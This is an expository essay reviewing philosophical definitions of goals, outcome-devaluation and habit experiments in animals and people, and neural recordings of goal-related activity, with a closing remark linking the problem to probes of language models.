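# Do Goals Exist in the Brain, and What Follows for Attributing Goals to AI?

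## What a goal is and what would count as a neural basis for one

In the broadest sense, a goal is a future state that a person, animal or machine is disposed to bring about. People routinely explain one another's behaviour by goals. When a woman reaches for a cup and grasps it, people watching will say she wants a drink. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain behaviour in much the same way, and people now also describe AI systems as trying to win a game or finish a task. Researchers disagree about whether these descriptions refer to anything inside the brain or the program.

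"She wants a drink" can mean that some state in the woman's brain represents the drink and helped cause her arm to move. It can also merely summarize what her arm did. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, a theory of how goals guide action, notes that "reaching for the cup" describes the path of a hand far more briefly than a record of its movements would, and that an observer can use the phrase while knowing nothing about brains. Hommel argues that the goal in that description is mainly in the observer's head. Experiments are needed to determine whether anything in the actor's brain matches it.

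### Goals as inner states and goals as patterns of behaviour

Most definitions in psychology treat a goal as something inside the agent. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) quotes Elliot and Fryer, who define a goal as "a cognitive representation of a future object" that the agent is committed to approaching or avoiding. They add that this representation causally influences what the agent does now. Austin and Vancouver, whose survey of the field Hommel takes as a starting point, define goals more broadly as "internal representations of desired states", which may be outcomes, events or processes. A daydream about a house by the sea would meet Austin and Vancouver's definition but not Elliot and Fryer's, because the daydreamer hasn't committed to getting one.

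Both definitions depend on the word "representation", which has no agreed definition either. Ramnerö and Törneke borrow a definition from the psychologist Gallistel, in which a representation is a system of symbols whose structure matches some part of the environment, and which the animal uses to make decisions that anticipate events there. A goal representation, accordingly, is an internal state that stands for an outcome and helps to steer action towards it. Because the state has to be used in this way, brain activity that merely accompanies the reach for the cup would not qualify. Hommel's use of the term requires neither awareness nor understanding of the goal.

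Heyes and Dickinson asked what evidence would show that an animal, which cannot report its goals, is acting on one. They counted an action as goal-directed if the animal shows that it knows what the action leads to (the belief criterion) and that it wants that result (the desire criterion). In a later reply to critics, *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they again called for experimental evidence that belief and desire combine rationally to produce the action. Experimenters can test for the desire by making the outcome unwanted and seeing whether the animal stops, a method called outcome devaluation. Neither criterion is enough on its own because, as Bennett (1991) explains in *How to read minds in behavior*, an observer can infer a creature's wants from its behaviour only by assuming something about its beliefs, and vice versa. For example, the woman probably wants a drink if she thinks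 the cup is full, but she may be clearing the table if she thinks it is empty.

Behaviour analysts, following B. F. Skinner, define goals without referring to inner states. Skinner held that there is no current goal to take into account. In his view, someone who says "I am looking for my glasses" is saying in short that acting this way has led to finding the glasses before, or that the search will stop once they appear. William Baum treats the goal as a quality of the behaviour. He considers walking to the city centre and walking to the beach two different activities, so there is no single activity of walking to which a separate goal could be added.

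Ramnerö and Törneke write from within this tradition and criticise both sides. People work for world peace, which nobody has experienced, so talk of that goal can hardly be shorthand for a history of past rewards. People also announce goals and then do nothing about them, which is hard to explain if a goal is only a quality of what they do. Against the inner-state view, they object that the future has no properties yet, so a goal has nothing to represent. This seems their weakest point, since an architect's drawing represents a house that nobody has built and still guides the builders. A brain state could similarly represent an unrealised outcome by recombining features of past experience.

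Some definitions of a goal outside behaviour analysis also don't require it to be represented. *Time-domain brain* (2025), which presents a theory of timing in the nervous system, uses "goal" for any state that a system is organised to seek preferentially, a definition that a thermostat arguably meets. Senftleben, Frisch and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous goal representations*, find that psychology still has no consensus on what the word means. Some researchers use it for a mental set, others for a template that directs attention, and others for a rule for the current task. A brain signal reported as a goal signal may therefore reflect any one of these.

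### Folk psychology and its vocabulary

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. Philosophers dispute how much this practice commits people to, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) sorts their answers into "heavy-duty" and "light-duty" ones. On a heavy-duty view, someone who says that the woman wants a drink is claiming that she has an inner state with that content and that it caused her to reach. On a light-duty view, the speaker is making a less definite claim. The best-known light-duty view is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because this helps predict what it will do. Eliminativists interpret folk psychology as heavy-duty and conclude that the states it names do not exist.

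Ordinary speakers have something less tidy in mind than either. *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios* (2015) analysed 322 descriptions of intentional action made up by members of the public. Intention ranked first among the criteria the participants used and desire ranked fourth, while the word "belief" and its relatives occurred four times in all. The belief-and-desire scheme may owe more to philosophers than to ordinary speakers, though other criteria on the list may partly overlap with it.

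The woman with the cup also helps distinguish goals from desires and intentions. Her goal is the end state, the drink, while her desire is the wanting, and people want many things they never pursue. Goals and desires differ little on the most widely held philosophical theory of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Nora, who desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, distinguishes more sharply between desires that involve pleasure or displeasure and goal states. An intention comes later in the process. Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, treats it as a kind of goal that the agent has judged possible, not yet achieved and up to them to achieve, and that now drives action or is ready to.

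A reward is what the agent gets, such as the water in her mouth or, in reinforcement learning (methods by which a program learns from trial and error), a number that scores what has happened. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) explains that standard reinforcement learning models have one component that describes the world and another that assigns reward, and proposes that both should come from the agent's goal. The distinction between rewards and goals matters for neuroscience because a reward can strengthen a movement even if the agent never represented the reward beforehand. A brain signal that tracks reward is therefore not by itself evidence of a goal representation.

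In the nineteenth century, Hermann Lotze, Emil Harless and William James asked how the idea of an intended result turns into the movement that produces it. Behaviourism, the school that restricted psychology to observable stimuli and responses, then dropped goals as unscientific, and Edward Thorndike ridiculed theories of goal-driven action. Hommel gives George Miller and his colleagues most of the credit for bringing the concept back in the 1960s, as part of the turn to cognitive theories. Yet *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo, 2014) observes that how the brain produces goal-directed behaviour was still largely unknown. Hommel considers much of the later theorising circular, because a researcher notices behaviour that makes sense in the light of a goal, infers a goal inside the agent, and then cites that goal to explain the behaviour.

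### Goals that only the observer has

In goal attribution, an observer explains or predicts a system's behaviour by saying what it is trying to achieve. People do this very readily. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduates a film, about two and a half minutes long, of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The others saw living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story, typically of two men fighting over a woman. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that one triangle "chases" the others, because a purely geometrical account would have been too hard to follow.

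Heider and Simmel noticed that seeing a chase already involves seeing a wish to catch. But the movements alone did not determine which goals viewers saw. When Heider and Simmel ran the film backwards for another group, the large triangle circled the house in front of the two small shapes. Nine viewers gave a definite account of this scene. Four wrote that the small shapes were chasing the triangle, and five that the triangle was leading them. They had all seen the same paths, but the goals they described depended on the rest of the story each had put together. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a 2023 review, reports that viewers also tell rich stories about newer films that use other shapes or plots without conflict. The effect may be limited to humans. *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes* (2021) found no sign of it in monkeys, although the few earlier monkey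 studies had mixed results.

The cardboard in the film had no goals, but the people who moved it between exposures presumably had a plot in mind, so the viewers may have been picking up real goals indirectly. The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) avoids this problem with thought experiments about small machines that nobody steers. One of them has two light sensors at the front and two motor-driven wheels at the back, and each sensor powers the wheel on the opposite side. When a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. It speeds up as it approaches and finally hits the lamp. If each sensor instead powers the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away from the light and slows down in the dark.

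Braitenberg jokingly calls the first vehicle aggressive and the second a coward. The reader has the complete wiring diagram, and nothing in it represents a smashed lamp or a safe dark corner. In *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a review of the book, Shalizi highlights the general lesson that it is easier to design a mechanism that does something than to work out how nature does it. Someone who had only watched the vehicles would probably have guessed that they contained far more machinery than they do.

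Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, divide the observer's reasoning into two stages. The observer first finds a future state that would make the behaviour a sensible means to an end, and then attributes to the agent a desire that represents that state. With Braitenberg's vehicle, the first stage works well enough, since "it is heading for the lamp" predicts where the vehicle will go. The second stage is mistaken, because the vehicle has no representation of reaching the lamp.

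### Three readings of "neural basis"

Human brains need not work like Braitenberg's vehicles. Hommel, who takes the vehicles seriously, gives three reasons to expect something goal-like in them. First, people activate codes for the expected result of an action before they act. Second, they respond to a mismatch between the expected and actual results, for instance by slowing down on the trial after an error. Third, they behave differently in the same surroundings, eating when hungry and stopping when full. Hommel concedes that the activity before an action might be a by-product with no causal role, and that even a reaction driven entirely by a stimulus could be accompanied by a prediction of its result and a check of that prediction. He gives more weight to the third reason, the variation in behavior. This variation rules out a device that responds only to its surroundings, but not a vehicle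 with a fuel gauge wired to its motors, which would also behave differently as its fuel level changed.

A neuroscientist who says that goals have a neural basis could be making a strong claim or a very weak one. The strongest is that the brain contains a dedicated, separable state for a goal. Some pattern of activity would represent the drink whether the woman reached with her left hand or her right, or asked someone to pass the cup. Changing that pattern would change what she pursued without impairing her sight or movement. Many computer models of self-control work this way, using a single unit in a network for each goal. Senftleben and colleagues compare such units to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that represents one's grandmother and nothing else.

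In their first experiment to test the idea, 25 volunteers judged the digit that appeared in a cued colour and ignored a second digit, and the colours changed every few trials. If each colour goal had its own isolated unit, switching from red to orange should be as hard as switching from red to yellow. The experiment gave initial evidence that the distance between colours affects how hard the switch is, as expected if goals are overlapping patterns across many cells. This is evidence against one unit per goal, but a goal could still have a dedicated state, because a pattern across many cells can be one state that stands for one outcome.

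A weaker claim is that several distributed mechanisms, none of which need be specific to goals, together produce what the word "goal" describes, so no single state is the goal. Verschure and colleagues take this view, denying that the brain has a central "goal nucleus" and assigning needs, values, memory and the selection of actions to different regions that have to work together. Hommel likewise locates the representation of a goal in the interplay between codes and processes. If they are right, damage in different places should impair the pursuit of goals in different ways, and no single injury should remove one goal and nothing else. The claim can become too easy to satisfy, since every behaviour draws on many parts of the brain. Its defenders therefore have to show that information about the outcome helps steer the action, wherever in the brain that information is.

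The weakest claim is that the brain produces behaviour that fits the description of having a goal. This suits Baum's definition and Dennett's stance, and it makes a neural basis trivial. Any creature with a brain that acts as if it had a goal has a neural basis for that goal, and no brain recording could show otherwise. Its behaviour could still fail to fit the description. Heyes and Dickinson insist that scientists specify when an explanation by beliefs and desires would be unacceptable, because folk psychology is so hard to falsify that people will extend it to sunflowers turning towards the light and mimosa leaves responding to touch.

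## Behavioural tests of whether an action is done for its outcome

A rat that presses a lever because it expects food looks the same as one that presses only because earlier food strengthened the movement. Thorndike held that a reward only strengthens the connection between a situation and a movement, so the animal needs no idea of what the movement will bring. Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, held that rats learn what leads to what. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, argues that psychologists made little progress on this dispute while they had no experiment that could distinguish the two accounts. Outcome devaluation can distinguish them, because they predict different behaviour once the rat no longer wants the food.

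### Making a food unwanted

In the fullest version of the test, a rat first learns two actions for two foods, such as pressing one lever for pellets and another for a sugar solution. The experimenter then withdraws the levers and makes one food unwanted, often by pairing it with illness. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats had 15 minutes with one food and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. On alternate days they had the other food and a harmless injection of saline. The experimenters repeated this two-day cycle five times. Letting the rat eat its fill of one food just before the test is quicker, but *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation* notes that the lasting effects of satiety on actions were unknown.

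Finally, the levers return and the rat can press either one, but neither delivers food. A rat that presses to get a particular food should now press less on the lever that used to deliver the food it no longer wants. The other lever serves as the control, because a full or queasy rat may do less of everything. A Braitenberg vehicle with a fuel gauge wired to its motors would slow down when full, but it would not stop working for one fuel while still working for another.

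The test has to run without food because the food itself could teach the rat to stop pressing. If the lever still delivered the sickening pellets, the unpleasant result of each press would discourage pressing even in a rat that had no idea beforehand what the lever did. Without pellets, the rat never experiences a press followed by a bad pellet, so it can press less only by combining what it learned about the lever with what it has since learned about the food. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as controls while no food came, but less than controls once the lever delivered pellets again. If only the second test had been run, the rats would have seemed to be acting on foresight.

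Experimenters can also test the effect of making an outcome more valuable. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes an experiment in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. When both groups were later deprived of salt, the rats that had earned the salt solution pressed more than those that had earned water, although the lever now delivered nothing. They had learned that the solution was salty before they needed salt.

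Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria are belief and desire. Devaluation changes the desire, while contingency degradation changes the facts that the belief is about. The food stays as attractive as before, but it comes just as often without a lever press as with one. In a harsher version, called omission, food arrives by itself and pressing delays it. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues in which rats earned either 120 or 360 rewards on each of two levers. A sugar solution then began to arrive about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers postponed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less, while the rats with more training kept pressing both. Unlike the devaluation test, these tests keep delivering food, so a decline in pressing may show only that the animal can learn the new arrangement. It is weaker evidence about whether the animal had been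 acting on knowledge of the old one.

### When an action becomes a habit

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type free. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the other group an aversion to the free food. When tested with no food available, the first group pressed the lever less than the second. The two aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone could not explain the difference. By Nelson's account, the rats had earned only 100 rewards before the test, 50 of them at one per press and 50 at an average of one per nine presses.

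Longer training changed the result. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500, all at one reward per press. After 100 rewards, rats with an aversion to the food pressed less than rats without one. After 500, the aversion made no difference until the lever delivered the food again. The rats then pressed less, which showed that they did dislike the food. This is the standard experimental evidence for a habit, an action that the usual situation triggers even if the animal no longer wants the outcome.

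Repetition is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Adams gave some rats many extra rewards while the levers were out of reach, so they had as much experience of the food as highly trained rats but had earned far less of it by pressing. They too became insensitive to devaluation. The reward schedule also matters. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that rats rewarded for the first press after a certain time were insensitive to devaluation after very little training, whereas rats rewarded according to the number of presses were not. A likely reason is that pressing faster earns more food when rewards depend on the number of presses, but makes little difference when they depend on time.

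Some rats never seem to form the habit. When Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several actions and rewards, the rats stayed sensitive to devaluation despite extended training, and one of their studies suggested that sensitivity increased. Using two actions and two foods, which gives the test its best control, may therefore also help keep behaviour goal-directed.

The test can also mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half the rats received the lithium injection straight after drinking the solution, and half received it six hours later, too late to turn them against it. When tested without sugar, the rats injected straight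 away did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, the first action also declined if the rats had tasted the sugar again since the illness. This suggests that a rat may have to taste a food again and find that it no longer likes it before the dislike can affect an action some steps away from eating. Until then, it is still working for a food it has no reason to think it dislikes. A decline is not always proof of a goal either. Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate drop in the second action to Pavlovian learning, in which signals of food prompt behaviour directly.

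*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless replicated the effect of overtraining in a very different set-up. A metal ring held the heads of the 27 mice still, which lets researchers follow the same brain cells under a microscope for days. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, with rewards scheduled by time, and trained on the final schedule for either two or seven days. Before each test, a mouse drank its fill of either the flavour it had earned or, to control for general fullness, the other one. It could then press the lever for ten minutes but got no drink. Mice with two days of training pressed far less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other, while mice with seven days showed no reliable difference.

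An omission test gave the same result. The mice received a drink every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock. Overtrained mice kept pressing and so received fewer drinks. Silencing part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, made overtrained mice sensitive to both tests again. However, *Bad habits–good goals?* (Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on habit and alcohol, mentions recent animal experiments from other laboratories in which extended training failed to increase habitual responding. The review places each response on a continuum between habit and goal-directed control.

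### Testing people

Human versions of the test use snacks, money, shocks and noises as outcomes. Dolan and Dayan describe a brain-imaging study by Valentin and colleagues in which volunteers learned two actions, each for a different food, and then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more of it. In a later test that gave no food, they chose the action for that food less often. In instructed versions, the experimenter tells people that one outcome has lost its value.

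People can clearly act for outcomes, so the harder task has been to produce a habit in the laboratory. Tricomi and colleagues reported one in 2009. Their 31 volunteers pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos corn chips on either one day or three, then filled up on one of the snacks. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing, as overtrained rats do.

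de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce the same effect, with 304 participants in all. The last two attempts, in New York and Amsterdam, repeated Tricomi's procedure closely. The Bayes factors in the table state how many times more probable the results are if extra training makes no difference to the effect of devaluation than if it does.

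| What people worked for | Participants | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value | Bayes factor for no effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Disconnecting the shock to one wrist | 1.77 |
| Avoiding an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removing one earpiece | 0.71 |
| Coins in a game | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Announcing that some coins now cost points | 4.04 |
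| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Eating one snack to satiety | 3.96 |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Eating one snack to satiety | 3.71 |

Devaluation worked in every experiment. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74 per cent for the disconnected wrist and by 2 per cent for the other. Extra training did not clearly change the effect of devaluation, even in New York, where the three-day group had pressed about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900. The noise experiment gave slight evidence that training mattered, but its most heavily trained group did not differ from its least trained.

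These failures don't show that people have no habits. In a diary study cited by de Wit and colleagues, a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average, so three days of training may be far too few. In a field experiment, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. Laboratory participants may also have formed habits but overridden them, since they had time to think. Some did keep responding for the unwanted outcome, particularly in the snack experiments, but they did so about equally after short and long training.

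Even when a person clearly fails to respond to devaluation, the cause may be a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and psychiatrists should consider both when interpreting patients' results. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder do worse than others on these tests. De Wit and colleagues think impaired goal-directed control is the more likely reason, because extra training did so little to produce habits in healthy volunteers.

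Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues later also failed to reproduce Tricomi's effect of training, but they drew a different conclusion. They sorted participants by how much their pressing had changed and found that most people in both the short and the long training groups had barely adjusted. They proposed that one day of training on the task is enough to create a habit.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. The participants knew that nobody would make them eat it immediately, and they might have been saving it for later or pressing out of boredom. So the researchers replaced snacks with money. They analysed data from 107 students who had learned, over either one day or three, to press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars worth equal amounts of cash. After this training,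 the students read a message saying that one of the two would now reduce their earnings.

Again, the amount of training did not significantly change the effect of devaluation. This time, however, 71 of the 107 students clearly adjusted their pressing, and most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. Those who clearly adjusted included 40 of the 52 students with three days of training and 31 of the 55 with one day, the reverse of what habit formation predicts. Students who still rated the devalued picture as relatively pleasant changed their pressing least (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern with the snacks when they reanalysed the two earlier datasets (correlations of 0.20 and 0.28).

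The critique is persuasive about the snack experiments, though correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained. The study also had no comparison group that ate to satiety, so the switch to money or the bluntness of the message may account for some of the improvement. The critique's main point still holds, and it is a practical case of the problem Bennett raised about inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour. Continued pressing counts as a habit only if the person no longer wants the outcome and knows it, so a student who misread the message and went on collecting gold was still pursuing a goal, based on a false belief.

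Tests that leave people no time to think give better evidence of human habits. In a study by Hardwick and colleagues, described by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, people learned which response went with each of four images, some in one session and others over four days. They then had to switch the responses for two of the images. When they had to answer almost immediately, those with more practice gave the old response more often than the others. With more time, both groups did equally well. The test changed the correct response but not the value of the outcome, so it shows that practised responses can escape control, but it doesn't directly show that people had stopped caring about what they earned.

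### What a passed test says about goals

Devaluation tests distinguish actions done for their outcome from actions that are not, a distinction that everyday talk of goals ignores. Nelson cites a diary entry, collected by the psychologist James Reason, from someone who set out to fetch the car but stopped in the back porch to put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket. A neighbour would have said that this person wanted to do some gardening, which would have fitted the behaviour but been wrong about what produced it. Likewise, people say that the woman reaching for the cup wants a drink without asking whether she would still reach for it after drinking a litre of water.

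The experimenter chooses arbitrarily which lever delivers which food, so a rat that gives up the right lever must have learned which food belongs to it. That information must be stored inside the rat and be able to combine with the food's present value to change what the rat does. This is close to what a goal representation has to do, and it is hard to reconcile with Baum's idea that the goal is only a quality of the behaviour. The test does not show what form the information takes. A bare link between a lever and a taste would be enough, as would a detailed map of the situation or, in a student, the remembered sentence that gold now costs money. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) offers one clue about the form, since damage to a taste region of rats' brains weakened the effect of devaluation only when no food was present to remind them of its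 value.

The goals in these experiments are also small and short-term. The outcome is a pellet, a coin or the absence of a shock, it usually follows within seconds, and the experimenter can devalue it within an hour or a few days. An experimenter cannot devalue a person's career in the same way and then watch whether she still goes to work. The test would misclassify some long-term commitments. Someone who no longer cares whether her friend moves house may still turn up to help because she promised. Her action would look like a habit, because it persists after the move has lost its value to her, unless the experimenter already knew that the outcome she cares about is keeping her word.

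## Recordings of brain activity that carries a goal

A rat that stops pressing the lever whose food has been devalued must have stored which food that lever delivered, but a devaluation test cannot show where that information is in the brain. Recordings of brain activity can help, but a signal for the goal is hard to separate from other signals because an animal usually faces its goal, moves towards it and gets a reward when it arrives. A neuron that fires faster as a rat nears a feeder may be responding to the direction of the rat's head, to its speed or to the prospect of food. It might fire the same way if the rat were passing the feeder on its way somewhere else. To isolate a signal for the goal, experimenters have to change the rat's heading while keeping the goal the same, and then change the goal.

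### Separating the goal from the heading

In *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023) did both. They attached each butterfly to a magnetic mount in a small round arena, where it could turn but not fly away, and lit a single green lamp to stand in for the sun. Each butterfly settled on its own direction relative to the lamp and kept to it. Every 90 seconds the experimenters moved the light, by up to 180 degrees, and the butterfly generally turned by about the same amount, which changed its heading in the arena but not its intended angle to the lamp.

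The experimenters used fine wires to record 113 neurons in the central complex, a part of the insect brain involved in orientation. Each neuron had a preferred direction, the heading at which it fired most. In 55 of them the preferred direction shifted as the butterfly turned to follow the lamp, as expected of a compass. The other 58 might have been goal neurons, or they might have responded to something fixed in the room, such as its magnetic field. So the experimenters gave 17 of the butterflies small electric shocks whenever they flew within 90 degrees of their chosen direction. The butterflies adopted new directions, on average about 130 degrees from their old ones.

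Twenty neurons shifted with the new goal but not with the lamp. Thirteen shifted only with the lamp, so they tracked heading. Another 19 shifted in both cases and fired before turns, typically to one side, which suggests they help to steer. The 20 goal neurons fired most when the butterfly faced away from its goal, and their activity changed before that of steering neurons recorded at the same time. They may therefore start the correction when a butterfly strays, though the order of events doesn't prove it. Researchers have used light to move a similar signal in fruit flies, which is a more direct test.

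The butterfly has a setting that experience can change, and its steering seems to depend on the difference between that setting and its current heading. A Braitenberg vehicle has no such setting. It heads for the lamp because of its wiring, and changing its course under the same lamp would require rewiring it. Whether the butterfly's setting stands for an outcome is less clear. These butterflies came from a population that does not migrate, and they flew in arbitrary directions with no destination to reach. Their "goal" is a direction to hold, much like the temperature set on a thermostat.

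An animal that can walk straight to its goal rarely faces any other way, which makes it hard to compare a neuron's firing across headings. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, solved this problem with a maze made of a honeycomb of platforms that rise and sink. The rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring ones rise, then steps onto whichever is better for reaching the goal. Often neither leads straight there. While the rat waits, it looks around in every direction, so the experimenters could compare a neuron's firing across headings at the same spot.

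The experimenters recorded place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Of 456 such cells in five rats, 142 had firing that also depended on which way the rat was facing relative to some fixed spot, and on average they fired most when that spot was straight ahead. The spots were scattered over the maze and beyond it, but their distribution centred near the goal. After the experimenters moved the goal, the spots gathered around the new one, while the places where the cells fired hardly moved. When the rats foraged for food on the raised platforms, only 13 per cent of place cells had such a spot, and those spots did not cluster around the old goal.

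No single cell in this experiment reliably indicated the direction of the goal; only the summed activity of many cells did. In the four seconds before the next platforms began to rise, that summed activity pointed less strongly towards the goal if the rat was about to choose wrongly. The rat could not yet know which platforms it would be offered, so the difference cannot reflect a plan to step onto one of them. It could still reflect a lapse of attention that weakened the signal and, separately, caused the wrong choice.

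### Intended and observed actions in the human brain

Recordings from individual human neurons are rare because they require electrodes inside the brain. In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) studied two men with spinal injuries. JJ, aged 55, could move his eyes, head and shoulders. RD, aged 40, could also weakly move his wrists and thumbs. As part of a trial of brain–machine interfaces, both had small grids of electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, which controls movement, and in the superior parietal lobule, a region further back that links vision to movement.

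On each trial, the participant saw a left or right hand holding a small object, and then an arrow that showed whether to lift, slide or rotate it, and in which of two directions. There were twelve combinations of hand, action and direction. A video then showed the action. In some blocks, the participants had to intend the action as the video played. JJ did this while keeping still, and RD did it by carrying out the action as well as he could. In other blocks, they watched the same videos without intending anything.

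The researchers then used the recorded activity to predict what the brain was representing, which is called decoding. The table gives their best accuracy in telling the three actions apart, where guessing would be right a third of the time. A "unit" is the signal from one neuron, or from a few neighbouring neurons that the electrode could not separate. Only nine of JJ's 747 units were clearly single neurons.

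| Recording site | Units | Intending | Watching | Decoder trained on watching, tested on intending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JJ, parietal | 326 | 91.1% | 77.7% | 77.0% |
| RD, parietal | 532 | 95.8% | 77.1% | 92.4% |
| JJ, motor | 421 | 73.6% | 72.2% | 62.5% |
| RD, motor, nearer the midline | 441 | 77.9% | weak | 66.7% |
| RD, motor, further to the side | 479 | 83.2% | weak | no transfer |

In the parietal lobule, a decoder trained to recognise "rotate" while the participant watched the action could also recognise it when he intended the action, and vice versa. The largest group of units there responded most strongly to one action, regardless of which hand would perform it. In the motor cortex, four to five times as many units responded during intending as during watching, and decoding generalised little between the two. It generalised mostly for the feature each site represented most strongly,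 which was rotation in JJ and the right hand in RD. Movement direction was hard to decode at any site.

The woman who wants a drink could take the cup with either hand, so a signal for "rotate" that does not depend on the hand has one of the properties a dedicated goal state would need. But the participants gained nothing by rotating the object, and the experiment did not test whether the neurons represented any result beyond the action. The shared signal also cannot be an intention by itself, because it was present when the men intended nothing.

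The overlap might simply have been a response to the video, since the same video played in both kinds of block. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment, with RD alone, in which the video often showed a different action or hand from the one he had been told to use. When he could ignore the video, they could not decode it from any region, although he was looking at it. When they told him he would have to report afterwards what it had shown, they could decode it from the parietal lobule with 52.9 per cent accuracy, choosing among four combinations of hand and action. The parietal lobule also continued to carry the action he was performing, while the motor cortex carried only that action.

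The information that neurons in RD's parietal lobule carried about the same video depended on what he had to do with it. This is a problem for the idea that each goal has a stable pattern of brain activity. It is less of a problem for the idea that goals guide the brain, because something in RD's brain must have kept track of his task, even if these electrodes did not find it. The recordings come from only five patches of cortex, each four millimetres by four, in two paralysed men, and people with intact movement may differ.

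### Decoding an outcome before it arrives

Brain imaging is coarser than recording with electrodes, but it can be used in healthy volunteers. Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025) combined it with devaluation in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*. They scanned 59 people who were playing a virtual slot machine. A shape on the machine determined which of two levers was correct. Pulling that lever returned a chip with a picture of a house or a face, and then a payout of 10 or 100 virtual dollars. Eight shapes covered every combination of lever, chip and payout, so expecting a house was not tied to pulling the left lever or to expecting more money.

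The researchers trained a classifier to tell house trials from face trials using only scans from the few seconds before the chip appeared. It succeeded in visual areas on both sides of the brain and in a patch of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal area associated with task rules. But the classifier might only have been distinguishing the shapes, since four always led to houses and four to faces. To check, the researchers regrouped the trials so that the groups differed only in their shapes. The classifier still worked in the visual areas, so its original success there may have had nothing to do with the expected chip. It failed in the left prefrontal patch, so the evidence that activity there reflected the expected outcome is much better.

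A classifier trained on scans of people looking at the chips could not identify which chip they were expecting. This bears on Hommel's first reason for believing in goals, that people activate codes for the result of an action before they act. If people activated such a code here, there was no evidence in the scans that it repeated the brain activity involved in seeing the result.

At the end of each block, the experimenters announced that either the house chips or the face chips were now counterfeit. Players who expected a worthless chip did best to pull the "wrong" lever and get their stake back, and they did so on about 90 per cent of those trials. Stein and colleagues tested whether people whose scans gave a clearer signal of the expected chip adjusted better. They found no such relation across the whole brain. When they searched only the prefrontal patch, they found it in 13 of the 361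 voxels (the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain). They did not correct this result for having searched several regions, and they call it preliminary. None of the regions they had chosen in advance showed the relation. The study gives fairly good evidence that the prefrontal cortex carried information about the expected outcome, but weak evidence that people used that information to adjust their choices.

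Decoding alone cannot show that a brain region holds an intention, because a classifier works from outside the brain and can use any difference in activity that separates the conditions. For *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals*, Ruiz, Lee and colleagues (2024) scanned ten people who saw an arrow and then waited for a cue before imagining a movement of the left or right hand. The classifier could distinguish this waiting period from rest in all eight regions tested, including one that the researchers had added because it is not usually considered motor. This does not establish that all eight hold the intention, since people who are waiting are also looking at an arrow and paying attention, and activity related to either would be enough for the classifier.

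A goal representation has to help steer action, so researchers need evidence that the rest of the brain responds to the signal. The weaker firing before a rat's mistakes is some evidence of this, and a relation between decoding and devaluation would be too if it held up in a larger sample. But in either case, something else could be causing both the signal and the behavior. Researchers have the same problem when they train probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a language model's internal activity.

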